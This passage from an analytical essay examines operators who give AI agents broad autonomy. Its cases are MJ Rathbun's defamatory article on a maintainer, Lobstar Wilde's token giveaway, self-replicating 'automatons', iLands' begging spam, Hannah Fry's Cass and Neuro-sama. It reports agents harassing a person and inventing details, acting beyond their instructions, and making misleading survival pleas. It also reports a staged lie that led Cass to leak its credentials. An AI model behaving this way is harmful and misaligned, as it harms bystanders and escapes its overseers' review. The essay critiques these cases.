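1. It looked up Shambaugh's profile and past work, and found at least seven accepted changes that also improved speed.
2. It noted that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh, while he had closed its own 36% one, and called this hypocrisy.
3. It searched the wider internet for personal information about him.
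4. It wrote about 1,100 words under the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and uploaded them to its website.
5. It posted a link under the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and tried again.

All this took two hours, according to the agent. In the article, it attributed the rejection to insecurity and described Shambaugh as protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh said the article also contained invented details. The comparison between the two speed-ups meant little because they were for different changes. Shambaugh had also worked out the 36% improvement himself before offering it to a beginner, which he would be unlikely to do if he feared competition. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

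In its second post, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons, and said it planned to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". It later apologized on GitHub and its blog, and kept sending code to other projects.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's public data. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article about eight hours in. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply. The story then went viral on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but nobody claimed the agent for six days. Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, shared the story with readers interested in computer security on 19 February, along with a Wall Street Journal article.

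### "you respond, dont ask me"

The operator then came forward in an anonymous post on the agent's website. Shambaugh quotes from the post at length. The agent ran on a virtual machine, isolated from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator told it to set and manage its own timed reminders for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions, finding projects and answering comments. It also had to create a website and write blog posts often. The operator's stated reason was that reading a blog was easier than getting messages. The blog therefore served as a substitute for supervision, but anyone could read a post as soon as the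 operator could.

The agent sent messages anyway. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Other replies included "respond how you want" and "any blog updates?" The operator repeatedly told the agent not to raise matters with them, so the lack of review was more than forgetfulness.

This arrangement gave the agent accounts, tools and freedom from review, though there is no sign it had money to spend. Its goal was fairly specific about code but did not cover how to deal with a maintainer who said no.

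For that, the agent had SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's character. The published version begins by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God". Several other lines bear on what happened:

- "Don't stand down" tells it to push back and not let humans or AI bully or intimidate it.
- "Have strong opinions" tells it to stop hedging.
- "Call things out" asks for "charm over cruelty", but without sugarcoating.
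- "Champion Free Speech" tells it always to support the First Amendment to the US Constitution.
- "The Only Real Rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information. Everything else is "fair game".

None of these lines instructs the agent to be malicious. Shambaugh found the file remarkable for being so ordinary, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes an elaborate "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat its safety training. But an agent told that it is brilliant and that people may try to bully it can easily attribute a closed pull request to bullying rather than to a good reason the maintainer had. The rule against being an asshole was supposed to limit this, but it was one instruction among many, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

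OpenClaw's default file is milder. It contains the words "You're becoming someone", and its core principles include being "genuinely helpful", a phrase missing from the published version.

### Who decided to publish it?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% |
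| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% |

The evidence against a person posing as an agent is strong. Few people could work at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, or research and write two posts of about 1,000 words each so quickly. The posts are also full of habits typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. Unlike the posts, the statement uses the curly apostrophes that a word processor inserts. In favor of a human impostor, Shambaugh mentions that no such attack had happened before and cites an estimate that humans were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. But that figure was the share of accounts with irregular timing, so it is weak evidence about this case.

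It is much harder to tell whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have done so with one short message at any point in the 59 hours. Shambaugh had no records beyond what GitHub makes public. On 12 February, Willison (2026) wrote in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

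Several details suggest the agent acted on its own. It already had a blog and an instruction to use it. It apologized and attacked nobody else, which would be strange if a troll were directing it, and the article stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was in charge. The agent also wrote on GitHub that it had received guidance only after the incident. But the same comment is muddled about who deployed the agent, so Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

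The operator's denial is also weak evidence, because someone who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh also lists the operator's anonymity, half-hearted apology and six-day delay as reasons for suspicion, and acknowledges that the statement and its SOUL.md could be made up. A reader of his blog suggested that the operator might have been role-playing through the agent and taken the rejection as an insult to a character they identified with.

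The activity data mainly rule out a human posing as the agent. So when Shambaugh puts the odds at almost four to one that the agent acted on its own rather than at its operator's direction, he is mostly judging what the operator was like. His estimate fits the picture of someone who answered in five to ten words and didn't want to be consulted.

If the agent did act alone, it is still unclear who wrote its character. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent may have made a milder one combative through its own edits, which the default file encourages. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. The operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. However, the free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake that a person is much more likely to make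 than a language model. The file also requires the agent to tell its user about any change, so if the agent did edit it, either it didn't report the edits or the operator paid no attention.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy doesn't matter much, because either way the case shows that personalized harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. That's true for the person attacked, but the degree of autonomy matters more for prevention. Someone who read the agent's posts before publication could have stopped an attack that the agent started, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

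### Was it done for attention?

There is no sign that MJ Rathbun had much of an audience before 11 February, so if attention encouraged the operator to let it publish without review, it must have been attention the operator hoped to get. The operator thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment", which implies some interest in how people would react, and had the agent blog publicly although a private log would have been enough. But a blog about bugs in scientific software was unlikely to attract much attention, and Shambaugh also saw little reason to expect beforehand that the article would spread.

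Anonymity also made it hard for the operator to gain followers, a job or a reputation from the story. But the choice may have been provisional, since an anonymous operator could stay hidden after a scandal but still come forward to take credit if the agent fixed an important bug.

The operator's precautions explain the lack of review better than a hope of fame does. The virtual machine protected the operator's data, the separate accounts protected their identity, and using models from several companies made it less likely that any one company would notice a problem. In the model of the operator's choice, these precautions reduce *L*, the operator's own loss, without reducing *X*, the loss to others. If *L* is close to zero, even mild curiosity can make an unreviewed agent seem worthwhile.

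Attention more plausibly explains what happened after the story spread. The operator knew about the reaction, since the agent had reported the negative feedback and the operator complained about "the mob" in the statement. Yet the operator left the agent running and never explained why. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

That would make the operator a fascinated spectator, which is slightly different from someone performing for an audience. The operator admits to only one response to the criticism, which was telling the agent "you should act more professional". If the agent's confused comment on GitHub is right, it was also told not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers. Someone who wanted to keep an audience entertained would be unlikely to ask for fewer arguments.

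Somebody did try to profit by launching a memecoin called RATHBUN one or two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News. Shambaugh considers a pump and dump a possible motive if the attack was staged, but he thinks opportunistic strangers probably launched the token. A stranger had also launched GOAT. There is no evidence that the operator owned any RATHBUN or received fees from it.

### The damage, and the false quotations

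Shambaugh had chosen none of this, so the harm to him was external. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its article rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion. He worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the article and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite.

He was also unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an agent and not an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, and he had time to publish a rebuttal quickly. He thinks this worked, at least for now, but that most people would be less prepared.

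In his first post, Shambaugh compared the attack to blackmail and called it an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The second description fits better, because the agent didn't threaten to reveal anything unless he accepted its code. It published the attack first and linked to it with the demand "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison still considered this significantly worse than AI Village's unwanted emails, which had wasted people's time but hadn't attacked anyone's reputation to get code accepted.

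The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

By 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica had published an article about the case that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations. According to the AI Incident Database, an author later explained that the quotations were an AI's paraphrase, which he had used by mistake. Ars Technica retracted the article, and its editor-in-chief apologized to Shambaugh and to readers.

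The retraction also caused confusion. It said only that the story didn't meet the site's standards, so some people concluded that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. These errors came from the attention rather than from the agent, since the site would not have published an article if the story hadn't gone viral.

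The attention also made it riskier to leave the agent running. Readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with attempted prompt injections and a phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. The operator had told the agent to check GitHub for mentions and respond, so it could have read instructions from strangers trying to hijack it. There is no evidence that anyone succeeded.

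Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. By the time he published his fourth post, the account was no longer active. The operator's identity and the earlier versions of SOUL.md remain unknown. Because the operator had switched between several companies' models, it isn't clear which model wrote the article.

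## Agents told to earn money to keep running (2026)

Nine days after MJ Rathbun published its article, another OpenClaw user gave an agent a large sum of money, which Rathbun apparently never had. Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had kept this agent private for weeks. It could read and write, but it couldn't spend anything or contact anyone except him. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he explains that he changed this because "harmless is boring and I got bored."

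On 20 February 2026, Pash gave the agent, now called Lobstar Wilde, $50,000 in SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), an X account, and access to trading services. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that its task was to turn the money into $1 million and document the journey on X. Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. Both goals are open-ended, and Pash let the agent post and pay people without asking him, so it held all five grants. He had also advised other developers to shape an agent's desires and avoid telling it what not to do.

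Strangers soon launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and named it as the recipient of the creator fees. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time, sending it to some of the people who begged for money in its replies, and mocking them in public. Pash enjoyed this and noticed that it paid for itself, because the posts drew attention and the resulting trades sent fees to the wallet.

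### The $300 tip

Then a user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million. ForkLog quotes the accompanying message: "If he dies tomorrow, I will laugh. Keep me posted."

The value of the gift depends on who is counting:

| Basis | Value of the tokens | Price per token |
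|---|---|---|
| ForkLog | $250,000 | 0.48 cents |
| SolanaFloor | $441,000 | 0.84 cents |
| What the recipient got by selling | about $40,000 | 0.08 cents |
| SolanaFloor, after the publicity | almost $550,000 | 1.05 cents |

The first two figures probably differ because the price was moving quickly and reporters checked it at different times. The $40,000 is much lower because the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and there were few buyers, a problem that Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* also mentions. White's *The scam of all scams* describes the same gap between paper value and sale value for a different token.

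This market may have been thin. Memecoins usually trade against a pool that contains some of the token and some SOL, and in the simplest design the software keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool's SOL is worth *M* and somebody sells tokens with a paper value of *V*, the seller receives *MV/(M + V)*, which is always less than *M*. A paper value of $441,000 and proceeds of $40,000 imply that the pool held only about $44,000 of SOL. If the paper value was $250,000, the pool would have held about $48,000. These estimates ignore fees and any buyers who arrived during the sale.

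### Lost memory or a misplaced decimal point

Pash blames lost memory. The agent's conversation had crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but a crash skips that step. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent picked up the habit of tipping beggars from them, but didn't learn that its wallet already contained 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase.

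ChainCatcher also gives a rival explanation from X that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, but a decimal error made the amount a thousand times too large. The smaller number is about right for 4 SOL, since $310 would have bought between 37,000 and 65,000 tokens at the prices in the first two rows of the table.

But the agent sent 52,439,283 tokens, its entire balance, and an error of exactly a thousandfold would be very unlikely to match that number by chance. Somebody may have calculated the 52,439 from the amount sent. Pash's explanation is better because it accounts for the empty wallet without a coincidence, although it depends on records that he holds. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says that the agent misinterpreted the request, but on either explanation the agent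 understood the request well enough and got the amount wrong. A wallet-enforced limit on single transfers would have prevented the loss in both cases.

### A profitable mistake

Within 24 hours, LOBSTAR's total value reached roughly $13 million, with about $42 million in trading. The agent's post about its mistake got 600,000 impressions. "Every insult generated trading volume," Pash writes. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, up from $50,000 three days earlier. Fees could plausibly explain most of that gain, since $250,000 is only about 0.6% of $42 million.

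The tokens the agent gave away had cost Pash nothing and would have sold for perhaps $40,000. In the model of the operator's choice, the mistake therefore added far more to *A*, the income from attention, than to *L*, the operator's own loss. This is the clearest case so far of an audience paying for a failure that human review would have prevented.

It also explains why some traders suspected a stunt. Pash had a motive, at least in hindsight, and the public record of the transfer can't show whether it was one, because an accomplice could have sold the tokens just as a lucky stranger would. But his technical explanation is specific and rather embarrassing for someone who builds agents for a living. He admits that he was running an old version of OpenClaw and overlooked a kind of memory loss he already knew about. An honest mistake seems somewhat more likely than a stunt.

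As with GOAT, any losses from trading fell on people who had chosen to buy a memecoin. The agent then tried something potentially more dangerous, paying strangers $500 each to do tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It told a man in Utah to walk towards a mountain until walking became climbing, and he climbed a peak in the snow. He had agreed to do it and came to no reported harm, but trading fees could not have made up for an accident there.

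### The Automaton

Lobstar Wilde would have kept running with an empty wallet, because Pash paid for its model separately. In the same week, the developer Sigil Wen released a program that has no such support. According to CryptoRank, Wen announced it on X on 17 February as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Conway Research's *automaton*, the project's GitHub page, gives the central rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

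Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

1. When somebody first starts an automaton, the program creates a crypto wallet for it and connects it to Conway's services.
2. A timer wakes the agent at intervals. It looks for ways to earn money, such as building a product, writing posts or taking on jobs.
3. It pays for computing through a standard called x402. A server answers a request with a price, the agent signs a payment in stablecoins and repeats the request, and the server checks the payment and delivers.
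4. The program keeps track of the balance. As the money runs down, it restricts what the agent can do, and at zero it stops the loop.
5. An agent that has earned enough can start a copy of itself, put some money in the copy's wallet and write its first instructions. The copy then has to earn its own keep.

The agent can also edit its own code while it runs. Wen's safeguards include logs, a history of every version, files the agent can't change, and limits on how often it can make changes. Wu Shuo Blockchain points out that an independent audit would have to establish whether these measures resist prompt injection.

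The announcement received nearly 6 million views, and there were more than 18,000 registered agents within days, according to Nancy (2026) in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*. People also launched a token called CONWAY, whose total value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. Its promoters claimed that part of the trading fees would go to Wen, but how much he received is unknown. Nancy thinks his repeated indirect interactions with the token added to the excitement.

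TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a 19 February interview, reports that Wen was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, that agents used it up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards to keep up. So in the first days, Wen was paying at least some of the bills of agents that were supposed to pay their own. He expected most of them to fail and was vague about which ones made a profit and how, saying that an agent with a good strategy wouldn't advertise it, any more than a human trader would. That may be true, but it makes the central claim, that agents can pay their own way, impossible to check.

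### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to the announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, his argument centered on what he called "feedback distance". He argued that the longer an AI runs before a person checks and corrects its work, the further it can drift towards things that nobody wants. With today's models, he said, the result is mostly "slop", low-quality content that solves no real problem and isn't very entertaining. With models powerful enough to be dangerous, the same design would maximize the risk of an irreversible outcome. He added that an agent running on models from OpenAI or Anthropic is hardly sovereign, however much money it holds.

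Earning money gives an agent feedback only from the people who pay it. Someone defending the Automaton could argue that this is still feedback, since an agent that nobody wants to pay will stop. But a person who deletes an unwanted email has no effect on the agent's balance, and a successful scam raises it as much as useful work does. A survival budget therefore replaces a person who checks the work with a signal that leaves out everyone outside the sale, and in the model of the operator's choice, those people bear much of *X*. Buterin seems to be right on this point.

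His remark about sovereignty partly weakens the case for his larger fear. An automaton that depends on a company's model is less independent than Wen advertised, but it is also easier to stop because the company can cut it off. The company can no longer stop it this way if the agent can switch to an open model on rented servers.

Wen argues in the interview that people will build autonomous agents anyway, so it is safer to build them in the open, where a community can watch, than behind closed doors. This is a general defense and doesn't answer Buterin point by point. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, similarly told Nancy's readers that it is futile to tell people what not to build, and better to shape the platforms on which such agents run. Openness lets outsiders inspect the code, but it also lets thousands of people run copies that nobody is inspecting, and 18,000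 registrations in a few days is a lot for a community to monitor. Bankless, a crypto publication, took a middle position and thought the idea worth testing in a controlled environment.

### Does the story earn more than the work?

The money in these two cases came from people who were interested in the experiment. Lobstar Wilde was told to make a fortune by trading, but its reported gains came largely from fees on a token that strangers had named after it. The best-documented money around the Automaton was speculation in CONWAY, and there are no comparable figures for sales of things automatons made. Similarly, HustleGPT's chat server brought in far more than its shop in 2023.

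Projects without a token have brought in much less money. In *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two*, Dutch AI Agents describe a public experiment that had dropped two of its four agents by 2 May 2026. The wallet then held about $114 in stablecoins, slightly more than the original $100, but it isn't clear from the balance alone whether any of it came from customers. The money would last some 113 days, mainly because dropping the two agents had brought computing costs back down to about one euro a day.

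The pattern is biased, because few reporters would cover an agent that paid for itself with dull work. It does suggest that an operator who needs an agent to cover its costs realistically has to either make it interesting to a crowd or have it approach many people one at a time. Many journalists encountered the second approach in September.

### iLands

iLands is a platform on which people create AI agents that post, make things, socialize and look for paid work. By September its agents were writing to journalists, lawyers and academics around the world. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of their offers. One agent would check the facts in an article for $20. Another had found small mistakes in out-of-print maps, and a third claimed to watch exposed surveillance cameras and would describe what happened, for a fee.

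Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen such messages in three days. The first pointed out that a poem on his website's 404 error page repeated a myth about how the error got its number. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he objects that the agents were trying to sell him the kind of work he does for a living, at a time when he needed work himself. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies the possible moral status of AI, counted about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most went on to ask for money in some way.

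Some of the agents pleaded for work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes one called Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days. Yun said, "I run on an internal token budget that drains with every action", and added that this made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child.

### From a budget to a stranger's inbox

Smith (2026) also posted a statement in which the founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, explains the agents' budgets. A "token" here is a unit of account worth about a tenth of a cent of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, or $3 to $10, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so it can run for 13 to 43 days before it needs more. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. This had happened to only 173 of more than 27,000 agents, and the company was covering a lot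 of the costs.

Fewer than 1% of agents were in Deep Rest, and none of those had stopped for good, so Yun's appeal was misleading even if it described the budget accurately. Yun presumably described its circumstances the way desperate people write. That requires no intention to deceive, but the recipient still feels the pressure.

The agents sent so many emails because one sale could cover the cost of many of them. A $20 sale buys 20,000 tokens, enough to keep an average agent running for almost three months. Even if writing each email used up a whole day's spending of 23 cents, the agent would break even with one sale in every 87 emails. If an email cost one cent (an invented figure), one sale in 2,000 would be enough. If each of those 2,000 recipients spent a minute on the email, they would lose more than 33 hours in total, which the agent's balance doesn't include.

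Agents also tend to choose the same targets, because they run on similar models and have a similar need for money. Each may send only a few polite, well-researched emails, but thousands of them are likely to write to the same sympathetic philosopher. A limit on each agent's emails wouldn't have helped Sebo much, because his 40 messages could have come from 40 different agents.

Ordinary spam is easy to recognize because the sender knows nothing about the reader. Agents that research their targets make it harder to recognize. An iLands agent used a Hacker News comment by the developer of DB Pro, a database program, to offer him market research for $20. He admitted that he couldn't fault the targeting. A second agent used a detail from the same discussion to press him harder.

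Things That Caught My Attention's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) argues that such systems have an incentive to keep extending their reach without obvious safeguards. In AI Village, agents had already emailed strangers in bulk when someone asked them only for acts of kindness. On iLands, the goal of earning money never ends, because an agent's balance starts to fall again as soon as it is paid.

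### The company's response

Tang apologized to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may well be accurate, but it doesn't settle who was responsible, because iLands had designed the budget, encouraged agents to earn their living and let them send email, so nobody needed to order them to beg. The company added a link for unsubscribing from one agent or all of them, which Koebler confirmed. Tang also said the company was reviewing limits on the number of emails, controls to stop contact, and a way to prevent many agents from writing to the same person.

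An unsubscribe link leaves recipients to opt out themselves, and only after they have received at least one email. Coordination between the agents would help recipients more, but in September it was still under review. Further complaints followed. On 21 September, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) described an agent's email pitching a five-page adventure to a games website, though the email was sent before the apology.

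The bad publicity doesn't seem to have hurt iLands. By 23 October its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, listed 77,508 active agents, nearly three times the number in Tang's statement. In August the company had boasted of more than 700 agents with X accounts, according to Tangermann, and 5,210 had been active on X by October. Nobody can say how many of the new users came because of the news stories.

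The home page also lists the results the company is proudest of. An agent called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work and got a paid commission and "a public debate about AI agency". Another, Zack Addy, became the first agent verified to have earned dollars after writing to the philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Part of the appeal of both letters was surely that an AI had written them. Other sales look more like ordinary business, including $25 for a history of a railway tunnel and $105 for improving a company's visibility online. One buyer paid $20 for a game adventure priced at $13, perhaps out of generosity or curiosity. The amounts listed for individual deals total $275. At the September rate of spending, 77,508 agents would use about $17,800 of computing every day.

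So other people are paying to keep the agents running, including the agents' creators, who can top up a balance on the iLands site. In the *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, some creators complain about agents that can't support themselves under the current system and ask for ways to take part "without requiring significant financial spending". An owner who has grown fond of an agent may find its falling balance harder to ignore than a journalist does.

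## Presenters and streamers who hand an agent the controls (2025 to 2026)

Unlike most of the operators described so far, professional presenters and streamers already have an audience when they set up an agent, and they constantly need new material for it. A security expert told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give systems like OpenClaw, "the more fun and interesting they're going to be", but also the more dangerous. Presenters and streamers mostly use agents in demonstrations meant to warn viewers, contests with a budget, or permanent shows.

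### Hannah Fry's Cass

In early May 2026 the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry published a YouTube video about an OpenClaw agent she had built with Brendan Maginnis, who runs the software company Sourcery AI. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Owens, 2026) reports that they gave it access to email, social media and a payment card, and about two weeks to work. When asked to name itself, the agent picked Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and the team called it Cass.

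Cass's first task was to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It found the right address and sent a complaint. Without being asked, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. According to Claw Times, Cass put its own email address beside her name, so a reply would have gone to the agent.

The team then asked for 50 paperclips. Cass found a bargain but couldn't get past the checks that keep bots from buying things, and its repeated attempts ran up more than $100 in model fees. Long failures are expensive because the harness sent the model the entire chat history at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit at step 1, two at step 2 and so on, for a total of *N*(*N* + 1)/2 units after *N* steps. That is 5,050 units after 100 steps and 20,100 after 200, almost four times as much. Discounts for repeated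 text would reduce the effect on the bill. A spending limit on the card wouldn't have helped, because the fees were for using the model, not for buying paperclips.

Next, Cass had to sell novelty mugs. It designed one with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop, although nobody had shown it how. The team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass sent out a stream of emails and posts but made no sales. It pitched the mug to the Science Museum, and told a technology editor at the Guardian that it was an AI with a deadline to avoid being switched off.

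### A stranger called George

For the last test, the team added Cass to a WhatsApp group and introduced a software engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. They warned Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and that it could recover the memory only by disclosing everything. Cass posted its usernames, passwords and API keys (the codes that give a program access to paid services) in the group, then put them on a public website. De Boer's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* says George phoned the agent, but the fuller accounts place the exchange in the group chat.

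The team had arranged the attacker, his lie, the warning and the mug deadline in advance, but there is no sign that they scripted Cass's responses. The test shows that a simple lie can work, but not how often, since it was tried only once. Freysa's rule against releasing its prize had held 481 times before it failed. The mug deadline may also have made George more believable because, if the tests happened in the order the video presents them, Cass's records already contained a threat from its real operators to erase its memory.

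Maginnis explained the leak to viewers using Willison's "lethal trifecta", the same combination that had put OpenClaw agents on Moltbook at risk. Fry stressed that a stranger with the right story can get an agent to hand over any password it holds. She also told viewers not to let Cass's incompetence fool them, because agents are improving fast. Tapen's outline of the video, in *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, includes a philosopher's broader argument that ticket queues, law enforcement and markets all rely on people having limited time to act. Agents remove much of that limit. Cass's unrequested letter to Parliament is a small example, since it took seconds to send and an office had to deal with it.

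The presenter of a demonstration like this benefits when the agent fails. If Cass had bought the paperclips and kept the passwords secret, Fry's video would have been much duller and its warning weaker. Presenters therefore have a reason to grant broad access and then set traps, even when they aim to make viewers more careful. But unlike many public experiments, this kind of demonstration ends after a couple of weeks, and the operator bears most of the damage. The outsiders affected were the people who received Cass's emails. The team could have spared them by reading each message before it was sent, and could have taught the same lesson about George with passwords to empty accounts.

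The warning seems to have reached some people. Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) recommends the video to anyone who is interested in agents but nervous about trying one: "watch Hannah do so instead!" If many viewers reacted like this, watching one supervised failure spared them failures of their own. But in *A Study On LLM Agents and What They Can Do*, a discussion on a forum for game developers, one person instead found it dark that threatening an agent's existence was the best way to get more out of it. The threat got Cass to send more emails but produced no sales. In *Cassandra*, a forum thread about the video, a reply to Altoid (2026) dismissed it as hype from an influencer who treated a language model as a person.

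Publicity of any kind can also attract new operators. Codedojo's blog post *OpenClaw* is by a developer who installed the program to find out "what all the hype was about". Two days later, he wrote about giving it his credit card to use on Amazon.

### Contests with a budget

In a contest, the agent gets money or a target, and the audience follows a score. HustleGPT and Alpha Arena used this format, and Cass's mug shop was a contest inside a demonstration. The format rewards anything that might improve the score before the deadline. An agent that can contact strangers usually sends more messages as a result, as happened on iLands. Alpha Arena avoided this problem by allowing its models only to trade.

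The podcaster Evan Ratliff made a longer, less tidy version, in which AI agents ran a start-up day to day. He told Scientific American that he then wanted to see what would happen if he added another human. An AI video avatar interviewed candidates for an internship, and an agent called Megan supervised the intern. Ratliff said this "went poorly".

The agents fairly clearly had more autonomy at this stage than before, since they had been managing a company's work and now had some authority over a person. Ratliff said he wanted to test what AI companies promise about their products, and hiring is a reasonable thing to test. But a series also needs new developments, and both motives were reasons to take the same next step, as they were when Andon Labs moved from a vending machine to a shop with employees. The applicants and the intern were the most exposed because they had come for work and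 could lose more than viewers, who risked only half an hour of their time.

Another weakness of contests is that viewers usually can't check the score. In October 2026, several accounts on X claimed that a two-day-old AI influencer called Juanito Bravo had made $13,700 from a single clip. *No one actually likes AI influencers* (Broderick, 2026) found no basis for the number. One person who promoted the story admitted, in a post he later deleted, that he had done it only to earn money from X's Rewards Program. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* had already described a "fake AI entrepreneur boom" in July.

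Inventing a result costs less than running an agent and can't leak anyone's passwords, but it harms people who believe the figures and spend their own money trying to match them. It also harms honest operators, because a real agent that makes $20 looks like a failure next to an imaginary one that makes $13,700.

### Neuro-sama

The most successful permanent show is Neuro-sama, an animated character that a language model controls live on the streaming site Twitch. A British programmer known as Vedal first created it as a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*, then relaunched it in December 2022 with a voice, an avatar and the ability to answer viewers. In January 2026 his channel peaked at 343,215 paid subscriptions, making it the third most-subscribed in Twitch's history. Assuming he kept $2 from each, he earned almost $690,000 from those subscriptions.

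Neuro-sama chats, sings, plays games and comments on videos. Nobody can approve each sentence in a live conversation, so the main safeguard is a set of automatic filters. When the model produces something prohibited, such as a racist remark or profanity, the character says "filtered" instead. Vedal can turn off any of these filters. He usually appears on screen too, as a turtle that often sits on the character's head.

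The early filter wasn't good enough. In January 2023, when the channel had almost 100,000 followers, Twitch banned it for two weeks for "hateful conduct". Most people attributed the ban to a remark in which Neuro-sama denied the Holocaust. Vedal strengthened the filter, began checking the training data by hand and started moderating the viewers' chat. He soon depended on the show for his living, so *L* was large in the model of the operator's choice, and a ban gave him a strong reason to tighten control.

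Vedal has still given Neuro-sama more to do over the years. It now has an account on X and has driven a toy electric car with human streamers on board. But the show hasn't moved steadily towards running alone. Vedal cut the streams from nine hours to two or three, partly because long ones became boring, and viewers encouraged him to appear more often. In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) analyzed 1,891 comments on a fan channel and found that viewers enjoyed both the character's autonomous behavior and its relationship with its creator. The commenters are mostly devoted fans, so casual viewers may differ, but for this audience a visible human seems to be part of the attraction.

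*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) calls Neuro-sama "fully autonomous". The label fits its live conversation fairly well, but people write its songs, and Vedal decides what it may say, when it streams and what it does next.

Viewers return to a permanent show because it is familiar, so its operator needs a disaster less than Fry did and would lose more from one. The risk is that something goes wrong while nobody is monitoring the AI. Hu and Freeman's commenters worried about emotional harm to viewers and about how hard it is to moderate an AI in real time. Smaller channels may have nobody in Vedal's role. Design Observer (2026) quotes FroggyLoch, who describes an informal rule in AI streaming that the human host should be present 30% of the time, but adds, "Nobody is monitoring that." Some streamers leave the AI to run everything.

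### N3on's stream that would never end

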